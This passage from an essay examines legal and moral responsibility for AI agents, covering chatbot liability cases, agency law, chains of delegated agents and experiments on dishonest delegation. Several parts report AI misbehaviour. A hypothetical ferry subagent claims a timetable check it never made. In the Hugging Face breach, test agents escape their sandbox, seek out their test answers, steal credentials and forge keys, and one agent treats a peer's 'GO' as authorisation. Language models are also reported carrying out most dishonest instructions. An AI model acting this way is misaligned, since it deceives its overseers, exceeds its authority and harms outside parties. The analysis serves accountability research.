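DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German decisions as signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static web pages. But the German claim, in Hamm, was for an injunction under unfair competition law, and the only money at stake was €260 for a warning letter. The court left open whether a firm is also responsible for false statements that a user prompts with leading questions. It allowed a further appeal, and in June the law firm MME (2026) described the judgment as not yet final.

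In LG München I (2026), decided sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, the Regional Court in Munich applied similar reasoning to a company that supplies the AI itself. It granted two publishers an interim injunction against Google. When someone searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, an AI Overview described the shop as a scam that lured customers into subscriptions and linked it to unrelated companies.

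Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites, so it had to act only after someone told it of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the overview was a new text, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the text with its sources. Readers' ability to do the same didn't excuse Google. The court added that Google's view would leave a gap in protection, because the publishers couldn't sue the other websites for claims those sites had never made, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

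Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Under that theory, the overview counts as Google's own statement for liability purposes but gets less protection as free speech. The court gave Google's freedom of opinion less weight because the text was produced by an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. A company may therefore be liable for a statement that nobody in the company has believed or read.

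Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Other courts may not follow Munich in every respect. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that a Berlin court ruled on the same question only days later. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich judgment and a second German decision take different approaches.

### When the user is the one who acts

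Even if the law treats an AI agent as a tool, it can be unclear whose tool the agent is, because the company that supplies it and the person who gives it a task both have some control. A US appeals court had to choose between them in August 2026.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an AI agent called the Assistant. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) explains how the Assistant shops on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store and tried to block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

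In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to the JOLT Digest, the judge distinguished users' consent from Amazon's own permission, which Amazon had withdrawn. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000. The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove access.

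The court reasoned that Perplexity doesn't itself access Amazon's computers, because its servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Nor does the Assistant, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Because the statute also creates crimes, the court resolved any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

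The outcome was not obvious. Stockopedia reported that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. But Tung later joined the decision to lift the injunction.

The court limited its holding to the meaning of "access" and to the facts before it. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions, in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026), so the August ruling stands while the case continues in the district court.

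The ruling helps providers more than users. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law teacher Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's customers, since the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If a ferry company's terms prohibit AI agents, the travel firm that sends one may be in breach of contract even though its provider is not liable. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that providers avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. The legal result may therefore depend on whether the travel firm's agent runs on an office computer or on the provider's servers, and the ferry company and the customer may both be unable to tell which.

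### Vicarious liability and the missing wrong

If a clerk carelessly books a customer on a ferry that isn't running, the customer can sue the firm in tort without showing that the firm itself was at fault. She has to show that the clerk committed a legal wrong in the course of his work, and that he was the firm's employee or in a similar position. If an AI agent makes the same booking, this claim normally fails because the agent has no legal duties to breach. People harmed by such mistakes therefore lose a claim that didn't depend on the firm's own fault when the firm replaces its clerks with software. Customers can often still sue under their contract, an option that isn't open to people who have no contract with the firm.

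A claimant may still find a person who did wrong. If a clerk saw a warning that the timetable check had failed and dismissed it, the firm is liable for his carelessness. If an engineer at the provider ignored a known fault, the provider may be liable for her carelessness, provided she owed a duty to people in the customer's position. But it is hard for a claimant to find out what happened inside another company.

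Under German law, liability depends less on the helper's own fault. Section 831 of the Civil Code makes a principal liable if a person it has given a task unlawfully harms someone, unless the principal proves that it selected and supervised that person carefully. If this rule were applied to AI agents by analogy, the claimant would not have to prove that the firm was careless. But the section concerns human helpers, and a firm that proved it had been careful would still not be liable.

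### Negligent selection and supervision

The customer can also claim that the firm itself was negligent. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling a human agent. Software needs no special rule, because a firm must also use its tools carefully. The customer must show that the firm owed her a duty, that a reasonable firm would have chosen, tested, restricted or checked the agent better, that this would have prevented the harm, and that the law compensates her kind of loss.

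American judges sometimes express the standard of care as a comparison that Judge Learned Hand made in 1947. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the size L of the loss:

B < P × L

In the invented figures used earlier, checking a booking costs the owner 100 and lowers the probability of a failed trip by 0.3, and a failed trip costs the customer 500. P × L is 150, which is more than the check costs, so an owner who doesn't check is negligent. If the check cost 180, she would not be negligent, and a customer who had to prove negligence would bear the loss. The check would still be worth making because it also earns the owner 60, but the comparison omits that gain if it counts only harm to others.

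An owner who ignored earlier skipped checks will have trouble defending herself, while one who took every reasonable precaution will probably win. The customer needs the execution record to tell the two apart. In the United States, she can demand the record from the firm only after she has sued, and only if it still exists.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one defence to claims over harm caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

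Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove every element of her claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The medical practice in Hamm would probably have lost its argument about autonomy under this law, but it could still have argued that nobody could foresee the false answers. In practice, the two defences may sound much alike. A firm cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can answer a negligence claim by arguing that no reasonable firm could have expected the agent to act as it did.

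### Defective software

Product liability lets an injured person sue a product's maker without proving carelessness. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Lawyers long disagreed over whether software was a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, settles this question by expressly including software and AI systems.

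A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The maker remains liable for defects that arise later from something within its control, such as an update. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a maker.

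The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about a system that outsiders can't inspect. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

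The directive doesn't help the stranded customer, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data, but not for property used only for professional purposes or for professional data. Someone who falls ill because an agent ordered the wrong medicine may have a claim against the agent's maker. The maker has a defence if it can show that, while it still controlled the product, scientific knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.

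Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation* (van Hövell, 2026), a set of slides on AI in medicine, lists the German government's bill to do so. The European Commission also proposed rules to help people prove negligence in cases about AI, but abandoned them in 2025. American law remains less settled. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot proceed, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design.

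### Duties to keep logs and supervise

The EU's AI Act could help claimants indirectly by requiring companies to keep evidence. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, including by ignoring its output or stopping it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

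These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary booking agent isn't high-risk under the Act, so the travel firm wouldn't have to keep its execution record even then.

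The Act doesn't entitle a victim to compensation either. LG München I found that it gave the publishers only a right to complain to the supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws. A missing log could still matter in court, because a firm that should have kept one will find it harder to prove that it was careful. Under the Product Liability Directive, breaching a mandatory safety requirement can also lead a court to presume a defect.

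### Proposals to adapt agency law

Under the rule that programs are tools, a user may have to honour a contract that she told her AI agent not to make, even if she set it up with great care. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argued that the law could treat such programs as agents without making them persons. Contracts would then bind the user only if they fell within the program's actual or apparent authority. For example, a hotel that knew about the user's £150 limit couldn't enforce a booking for £180.

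This would leave some outsiders worse off. If a human agent exceeds both actual and apparent authority, the other party can usually sue the agent instead. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so the hotel would bear the loss. It is also unclear how to apply a test of reasonable belief when another program acts for the hotel. A court would have to ask what the people who set up that program could reasonably have believed, though none of them knew about the booking.

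Other proposals concern harm rather than contracts. Many legal wrongs require intention. At the hearing in the Amazon case, another judge, John Hinderaker, asked, according to Stockopedia, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid this question by judging AI programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies behind them responsible. O'Keefe's idea of giving AI agents legal duties could serve a similar purpose, because a firm could then be vicariously liable if its AI agent breached a duty.

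Courts would then have to decide how careful an AI agent should be. If they compared it with a careful clerk, the firm would pay for mistakes that no clerk would make, such as misreading an oddly formatted timetable. That would be close to liability without fault, because the firm might have had no way to prevent the mistake. If they compared it with similar software, customers would bear the losses from any fault common to all such products. The clerk standard is better for customers and keeps a firm from lowering its liability by replacing a clerk with a less careful machine. But it may also discourage firms from using agents that make fewer mistakes than clerks overall, but different ones.

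*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that an AI has nothing to lose. That is a good reason not to expect agency law to control what AI agents do, but a weaker reason not to use parts of it to decide who pays, since under those rules the principal pays. The Canadian tribunal and the two German courts have already used existing law to attribute an AI system's statements to the company behind it, much as Gervais and Nay propose.

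### Who may still go unpaid

Even where the law assigns the act to someone, the injured party may be unable to get compensation for certain kinds of loss. The following table shows how the rules work for an agent used by the travel firm, assuming that the new EU directive applies. It simplifies national laws, which differ.

| Loss | Claim against the travel firm | Claim against the software's maker under the EU directive |
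|---|---|---|
| The stranded customer's hotel bill | Yes, if the firm broke its contract | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Wages her cousin lost by going to meet the ferry | Probably not, because he has no contract and lost only money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A customer's private photographs, deleted by the agent | Yes, if the firm broke its contract or was careless | Yes, if a defect caused the deletion |
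| The firm's own booking records, deleted by the agent | Does not arise, because the firm is the victim | No, because the data are professional |

The cousin is in the worst position, since common-law courts rarely award negligence damages to a stranger who has lost only money, partly because one mistake can cost many people small sums. The firm could sue its provider over the deleted records, but the provider's standard terms probably limit what the firm can recover.

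A good claim may also not be worth pursuing. Moffatt had to argue the case without a lawyer and waited 15 months after the flights for C$812. The injunctions in Hamm and Munich stopped false statements but compensated nobody who had relied on them. Other claimants will win against a firm that has no money or insurance, or against a private user who can't pay for all the damage his agent caused. If the firm was careful and the software wasn't defective, a claimant without a contract may have no one to sue.

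The party that pays is usually an organisation. The defendants in all four cases were companies, and if the travel firm is a limited company, its owner normally doesn't have to pay its debts from private savings. This suits the customer, because a company is more likely to have insurance than a clerk is. She can also receive full compensation without any individual admitting a mistake. The two German judgments come closest to penalising individuals. If the practice or Google violates its injunction, it faces fines of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months, which members of its management would have to serve. Under the Hamm judgment, this penalty applies only to culpable violations, so another false answer from the chatbot would not be enough by itself.

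## Chains of delegation and finding the responsible party

So far, the travel firm has mostly been the only principal of a single AI agent. But other companies may also give the agent instructions, and it may pass the ferry booking to another agent that handles only ferries. If the customer is then stranded on the quay, the owner may be unable to tell her whose mistake it was.

### Three sets of instructions

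Suppose a software company supplies the booking agent and licenses the model from its developer. The developer has trained the model not to keep trying when a website blocks automated visitors. The software company, as deployer, has told the agent to finish each booking within five minutes. The owner, as user, tells it to look up every connection. The ferry company's website blocks the agent, and finding the timetable elsewhere would take ten minutes, so the agent pays without seeing the timetable.

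Each instruction is reasonable by itself. The agent would have done the check if either the developer's rule or the time limit had been absent, so neither company is the sole cause. The owner sees only her own instruction and may conclude that she worded it badly. She can rerun old bookings with different wording, but only the software company can rerun them without the time limit.

When instructions conflict, an order of precedence determines which one the agent follows, but it doesn't ensure that anyone hears about the one the agent dropped. The agent should tell the owner, because it was her instruction. If it had told her that it couldn't check the ferry in the time allowed, she could have rung the harbour.

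Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to divide responsibility among such parties using Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts each decide for themselves what to do. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The model's provider is responsible for responding to a prompt, and the company that built the agent is responsible for acting on the model's response. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible.

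The principle helps to find the points at which someone could have stopped the booking, but it is less helpful for deciding who should have, because a party that could have refused may have had no reason to. It is also awkward when applied to outsiders. Burgess holds that a tool's settings are responsible for the access they allow, so a company whose systems an agent broke into might seem responsible for letting it in. His view that owners are responsible for their agents gives a better answer, but the owner is responsible because the agent serves the owner's purposes, not because the owner was downstream of anyone.

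### Handing part of the task to another agent

The Google DeepMind framework by Tomašev and colleagues covers chains in which agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. Each agent answers for everything it took on, including any part it subcontracts. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims from B under their agreement, and B claims from C under theirs. In the travel firm's case, A could be the agent that arranges the whole trip, B an agent for transport and C an agent for ferries.

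The framework starts with the rule that B should delegate a subtask only if there is a precise way to check the result. Otherwise, B divides the subtask further until B can check each piece with an available method. For example, "Arrange a pleasant crossing" is too vague to verify, but "Find a ferry that sails after 17:00 on 14 October and save the page that lists it" can be checked in seconds.

Even so, every part can pass its check while the whole fails. The train may reach the right town and the ferry may leave from the right port, but the station may be two hours' walk from the harbour. Whoever divided the task also has to check that the parts fit together.

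Monitoring is harder further down the chain. A has no contract with C, and B may not want to tell A who C is. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that B monitor C and send A a signed summary of C's performance. A then has to judge only whether B is good at monitoring, and might rely on an independent body's certification of B's methods. When B delivers its work, it includes the signed statements about C, and A checks both B's own work and whether B verified C's.

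Tomašev and colleagues also worry about what organisation theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If the owner asks for "the evening ferry", A may write "after 17:00" and C may choose a boat at 23:55. Nobody has disobeyed, but the customer will arrive in the middle of the night. An agent that queried the request would have prevented this, but the query would have taken up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

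The framework is a proposal, and the article reports no experiments on it. Some of its components already exist, including protocols for exchanging tasks and making payments between agents. But according to Tomašev and colleagues, the widely used A2A protocol accepts a task as complete without further verification, and the payment protocol AP2 can't verify the quality of the work. Existing tools are therefore better at handling permissions and payments than at providing evidence that a report is true.

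That evidence is badly needed, because requiring subagents in the OverclaimBench experiment made reports on incomplete reviews more likely to mislead. The experiment didn't test signed statements or mandatory checks, so it doesn't show whether the framework would work. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that for short, routine, low-stakes tasks, the overhead of the full procedure may exceed the value of the task. Buying a ferry ticket might be such a task, though missing the ferry can cost far more than the ticket.

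### One account made from several

The owner wants one combined report rather than a separate one from every agent. Matteo Baldoni and colleagues, who design organisations of software agents, have developed a structure for producing it. Each agent that takes on part of a goal owes an account of that part to a particular agent. The agent responsible for the larger goal combines these accounts into an account of the whole. If something fails, the account should reach an agent that can do something about it.

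The following example shows how a false report can pass through such a structure.

| Agent | What it did | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| C (ferry) | Used last summer's times without opening the timetable | "Ferry checked" |
| B (transport) | Checked the flight and train, and accepted C's report | "Three of three connections checked" |
| A (whole trip) | Booked the hotel and accepted B's report | "All connections checked" |

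Only C made up a check, but all three reports are false. If the owner opens A's execution record, she finds a message from B that matches what A told her. B's record contains a matching message from C. Only C's record would show that the check was never done, and that record may belong to a company she has never heard of.

A combined report such as "All connections checked" is true only if every agent's report is true. Suppose a tour has ten parts, and each agent's report on its part is true with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The combined report is true with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the agents all run on the same model, their errors will probably occur together, so fewer tours would contain errors, but those that did would have more of them.

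B's vouching for C's reports makes them more reliable only to the extent that B checks them. Suppose C doesn't check the timetable in 10 of 100 bookings but always reports that it did. If nobody opens C's record, 10 of the 100 final reports are false. If B compares every report with C's record and catches nine in ten of the skipped checks, 1 false report remains. If B compares only half the reports but signs all of them, an average of 5.5 false reports remain (10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9)). A receives the same signed statement each time and can't tell which bookings B checked.

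B's summary of the results can also hide a missing check. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, B's signed summary gives C's subtask a "quality score: 0.87". If B scored each of 20 connections as 1 or 0 and reported the average, one unchecked ferry would still leave an excellent-looking score of 0.95. The summary should instead name each part, the evidence for it and the agent that checked it. "Flight and train checked, ferry timetable unavailable" looks less impressive, but the owner would know to phone about the ferry.

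### The problem of many hands

Even with a complete record, it can be hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In government, he wrote, so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues expect long chains of AI agents to create a similar "accountability vacuum", because a user can't reasonably be expected to audit an agent several steps away.

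Responsibility can be split among so many parties that it is of no use to the person harmed, even when everyone knows who contributed. Suppose the stranded customer lost 500 and five companies each owe her a fifth of it. If each claim costs her 150 to pursue and recovers only 100, she has no reason to start. A single claim for the full amount would leave her with 350.

Small shares also weaken the incentive to prevent the loss. In the earlier figures, a check costs 100 and lowers the customer's expected loss by 150. A company that bears a fifth of the loss saves only 30 by checking, so it doesn't check, and neither do the other four. If the company gains nothing else from a successful trip, it must bear at least two thirds of the loss for the check to be worth the cost.

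One reply is to fix the shares in advance and make them unequal. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user against its subagents, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. The travel firm's contract could, for example, make the company behind B liable for all transport errors, including those of any ferry agent B uses.

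An AI agent has no money to insure anyone, so a company has to back the promise. The best choice is usually the company that can check most cheaply, because it then has both the means and a reason to check. But if the companies bargain over liability, they may put it on whoever is least able to refuse it. A small travel firm that has to accept its suppliers' standard terms could end up with nearly all of it.

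An agreement among the companies also should not limit what the customer can claim, because she never signed it. When several parties are liable for the same damage, the law often lets the victim recover the full amount from one of them, who can then collect the others' shares. This works well for her if the party she chooses can pay.

An agreement on how to share the costs determines who pays, but not who deserves blame. If an engineer at the ferry agent's company ignored a known fault, she is just as much to blame even if B's company agreed to cover the bill.

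### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and searched for the answers to their test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the entry into Hugging Face's systems to 11 July. Forlini's earlier *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) gives 9 July, which by OpenAI's account was the day an agent broke into a customer's application on another platform. Over the following days, the agents obtained some private data and access credentials from Hugging Face.

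Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and made it public on 16 July. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct much of what the agents had done. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model the agents ran on. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were involved, and published its full report on 26 August.

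Once the agents' origin was known, there was little doubt about which company had to answer for them. OpenAI had developed the models, deployed them and set the task. Many people inside the company were involved. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In June, a security alert led staff to the test, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't realise how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

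Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to its risks. It was owed prompt notice, a full account, help with repairs, compensation for its losses and protection against another break-in. The notice came nine days after the break-in, after Hugging Face had already contained it. OpenAI couldn't have reported a breach it didn't know about, but a company that runs such a test should be able to find out where its agents have gone.

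The account was more substantial. OpenAI investigated jointly with Hugging Face, published a detailed chronology and quoted from the agents' messages and reasoning. It also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour and publish their own report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted more. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* on 27 July that Hugging Face had asked for the agents' full execution traces as well as the computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Full traces would let Hugging Face look for anything OpenAI had missed or left out of its report.

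OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security team special access to its models for defensive work to help with repairs. Its August account doesn't mention compensation. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, tightened the isolation of its tests and required monitoring of the agents' reasoning in tests of its more capable models. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

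Other outsiders were harder to notice. The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and OpenAI (2026) reported that they also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI committed to notifying the owners of the services. Otherwise, an account holder might never have learned that an AI agent had acted in her name.

Delangue chose not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A public interest law group sued the company in a California state court on 29 September. The group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers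 the suit without merit. A court could now examine events that the companies had so far handled between themselves.

### Identifiers and signed records of authority

The two companies took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect their investigations, which they could do because the same credentials appeared in both. Several proposals would make agents easier to trace. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent and human participant to have a digital identifier and sign their messages with it. A company that received a suspicious request could then look up the sender.

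An identifier shows who is acting, but not whether they are allowed to. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish between capability, what a system can do, and authority, its right to do it. They want records that let someone trace an action back through each delegation to the original principal, and that prevent any party from credibly denying its part.

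For the travel firm, such a record might begin with the owner's signed permission for A to arrange one customer's trip for up to £600. A then lets B spend up to £200 of this on transport, and B lets C read ferry timetables but do nothing else. Each permission can only be narrower than the one before it, so if C tries to buy a ticket, the ferry company's software can detect that C has no authority to pay. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital tokens that work this way, letting each agent in a chain add restrictions.

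An episode from the Hugging Face breach shows what these records could prevent. One agent hesitated because it recognised that its task didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, so it couldn't authorise the attack. If the first agent had been required to trace the permission back to a person at OpenAI, it would have found that nobody there had given it.

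The same breach also shows how such a system could fail. The agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, so a record based on those credentials would have pointed to the wrong people. They also stole a signing key from a service on OpenAI's own network and used it to forge administrator credentials. Signed permissions are only as secure as the keys used to sign them, and they restrain an agent only where the software it deals with refuses requests without them.

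Permissions can also leave out part of what the principal meant. Bucci and Lu point out that a credential may authorise a kind of action without recording the purpose or conditions attached to it. A ferry company can't tell from "may spend £200 on transport" that the owner wanted the timetable checked first. Withdrawing permission may not prevent a mistake either, because the agent may already be completing a payment when the owner revokes its authority.

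A signature also proves only who made a statement, not whether it is true. If C signs "ferry checked" without opening the timetable, the owner can prove who misinformed her, but the customer is still stranded at the quay. The signed record is most useful afterwards, when the travel firm has paid for the customer's hotel and wants to recover the money from the company behind C. The customer shouldn't have to read the record, because the firm can trace the error through its suppliers more easily than she can.

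## How people behave when they delegate to AI and remain responsible

Under the law and most of the moral arguments, the owner of the travel firm is at least partly responsible for what her AI agent does. This protects her customers only if she gives the agent honest instructions, checks its work and accepts the consequences when a booking goes wrong.

### Vague instructions and cheating

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how honest people are when they instruct a machine. They used a common task from research on cheating, in which a participant watches a die roll that nobody else sees, reports the result, and is paid that number of cents. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a six earns 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that behaviour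 in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll herself | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
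| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always a six | 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as honest as the delegators in the first. About half delegated whatever the method, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could be vague about what they wanted.

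The researchers' explanation is that people avoid cheating partly because they want to see themselves as honest. Writing explicit rules means spelling out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked for a lie, because she left the method to the machine. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by 20 percentage points when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. The dial may also tempt people to settle somewhere in the middle, although between a third and a half of those who cheated with it did so to the fullest extent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

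The travel firm's owner would probably never tell her agent to recommend the hotel that pays the highest commission and call it the best value, but she might well tell it to maximise revenue per booking. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing company whose algorithm, set to maximise profit, urged drivers to relocate, which created an artificial shortage and raised fares. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan concludes that people do have a moral compass, but that delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore.

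### Who refuses a dishonest order

People give today's AI agents instructions in ordinary language, as they would a person. Köbis and colleagues therefore asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, for both a human and a machine. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people set explicit rules. The share was not significantly higher for machines than for humans.

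The agents' behaviour differed far more than the instructions they received. Another 975 participants acted as human agents and could earn a bonus by following the instructions. They carried out 42 per cent of the fully dishonest requests, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In a tax game, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other.

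When a firm replaces its clerks with software, it loses people who might have refused orders. An owner who tells a clerk to lie to customers has to consider that the clerk may refuse, and perhaps warn the customers. If an AI agent obeys the same order, nobody but the owner is left to object.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse dishonest requests. They wrote three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best, but it is the least practical because someone has to write one for every kind of task. The messages swayed GPT-4 more than the three newer models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four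 are now old, and current models may refuse more often.

Principals can also get dishonest results without ordering them, by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The travel firm's owner, who can test products on old bookings to find the most careful one, could use the same tests to find the one that misleads customers most profitably.

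### Delegating a hard choice

People also hand decisions to machines for reasons other than money. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 people were asked to choose between a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven children. The choice did not affect their pay. Some groups could leave the choice to another participant, and others could leave it to an AI. In the first experiment, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to the person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

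People who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Hüholt and Szech interpret the higher rating as a convenient belief that helps people justify giving up the decision, but the effect is small. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. However, an owner who wants to avoid a hard decision could also sincerely say that the AI would decide better.

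In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let people divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35 per cent used ChatGPT, although this took much longer and ChatGPT only gave the stranger a code needed for the payment. Those who used it gave the stranger less than those who did not. People with a more generous disposition were more likely to use ChatGPT, so the difference is unlikely to have arisen because only selfish people chose it.

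Delegation doesn't make people more selfish in every setting. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes work by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis in which people who delegated to AI divided money more generously but cooperated less in three other games. The number of people who influence the machine may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2021), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval found that people chose more selfishly when their choices made up only a small part of an algorithm's training data.

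### Who gets the blame

People may also delegate to avoid other people's anger. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this without AI in *Shifting the Blame*. Player A could divide 20 points equally among four players, or give 9 each to herself and player B and 1 each to the other two. She could also leave the decision to B. Afterwards, one of those other two could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

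When A made the unfair choice herself, she lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When she delegated and B made that choice, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. People seemed to see the advantage of delegating, because 56 per cent did so when punishment was possible, compared with 17 per cent when it was not. Over ten rounds with changing partners, the victims kept punishing A less when she delegated, and more people in A's position delegated.

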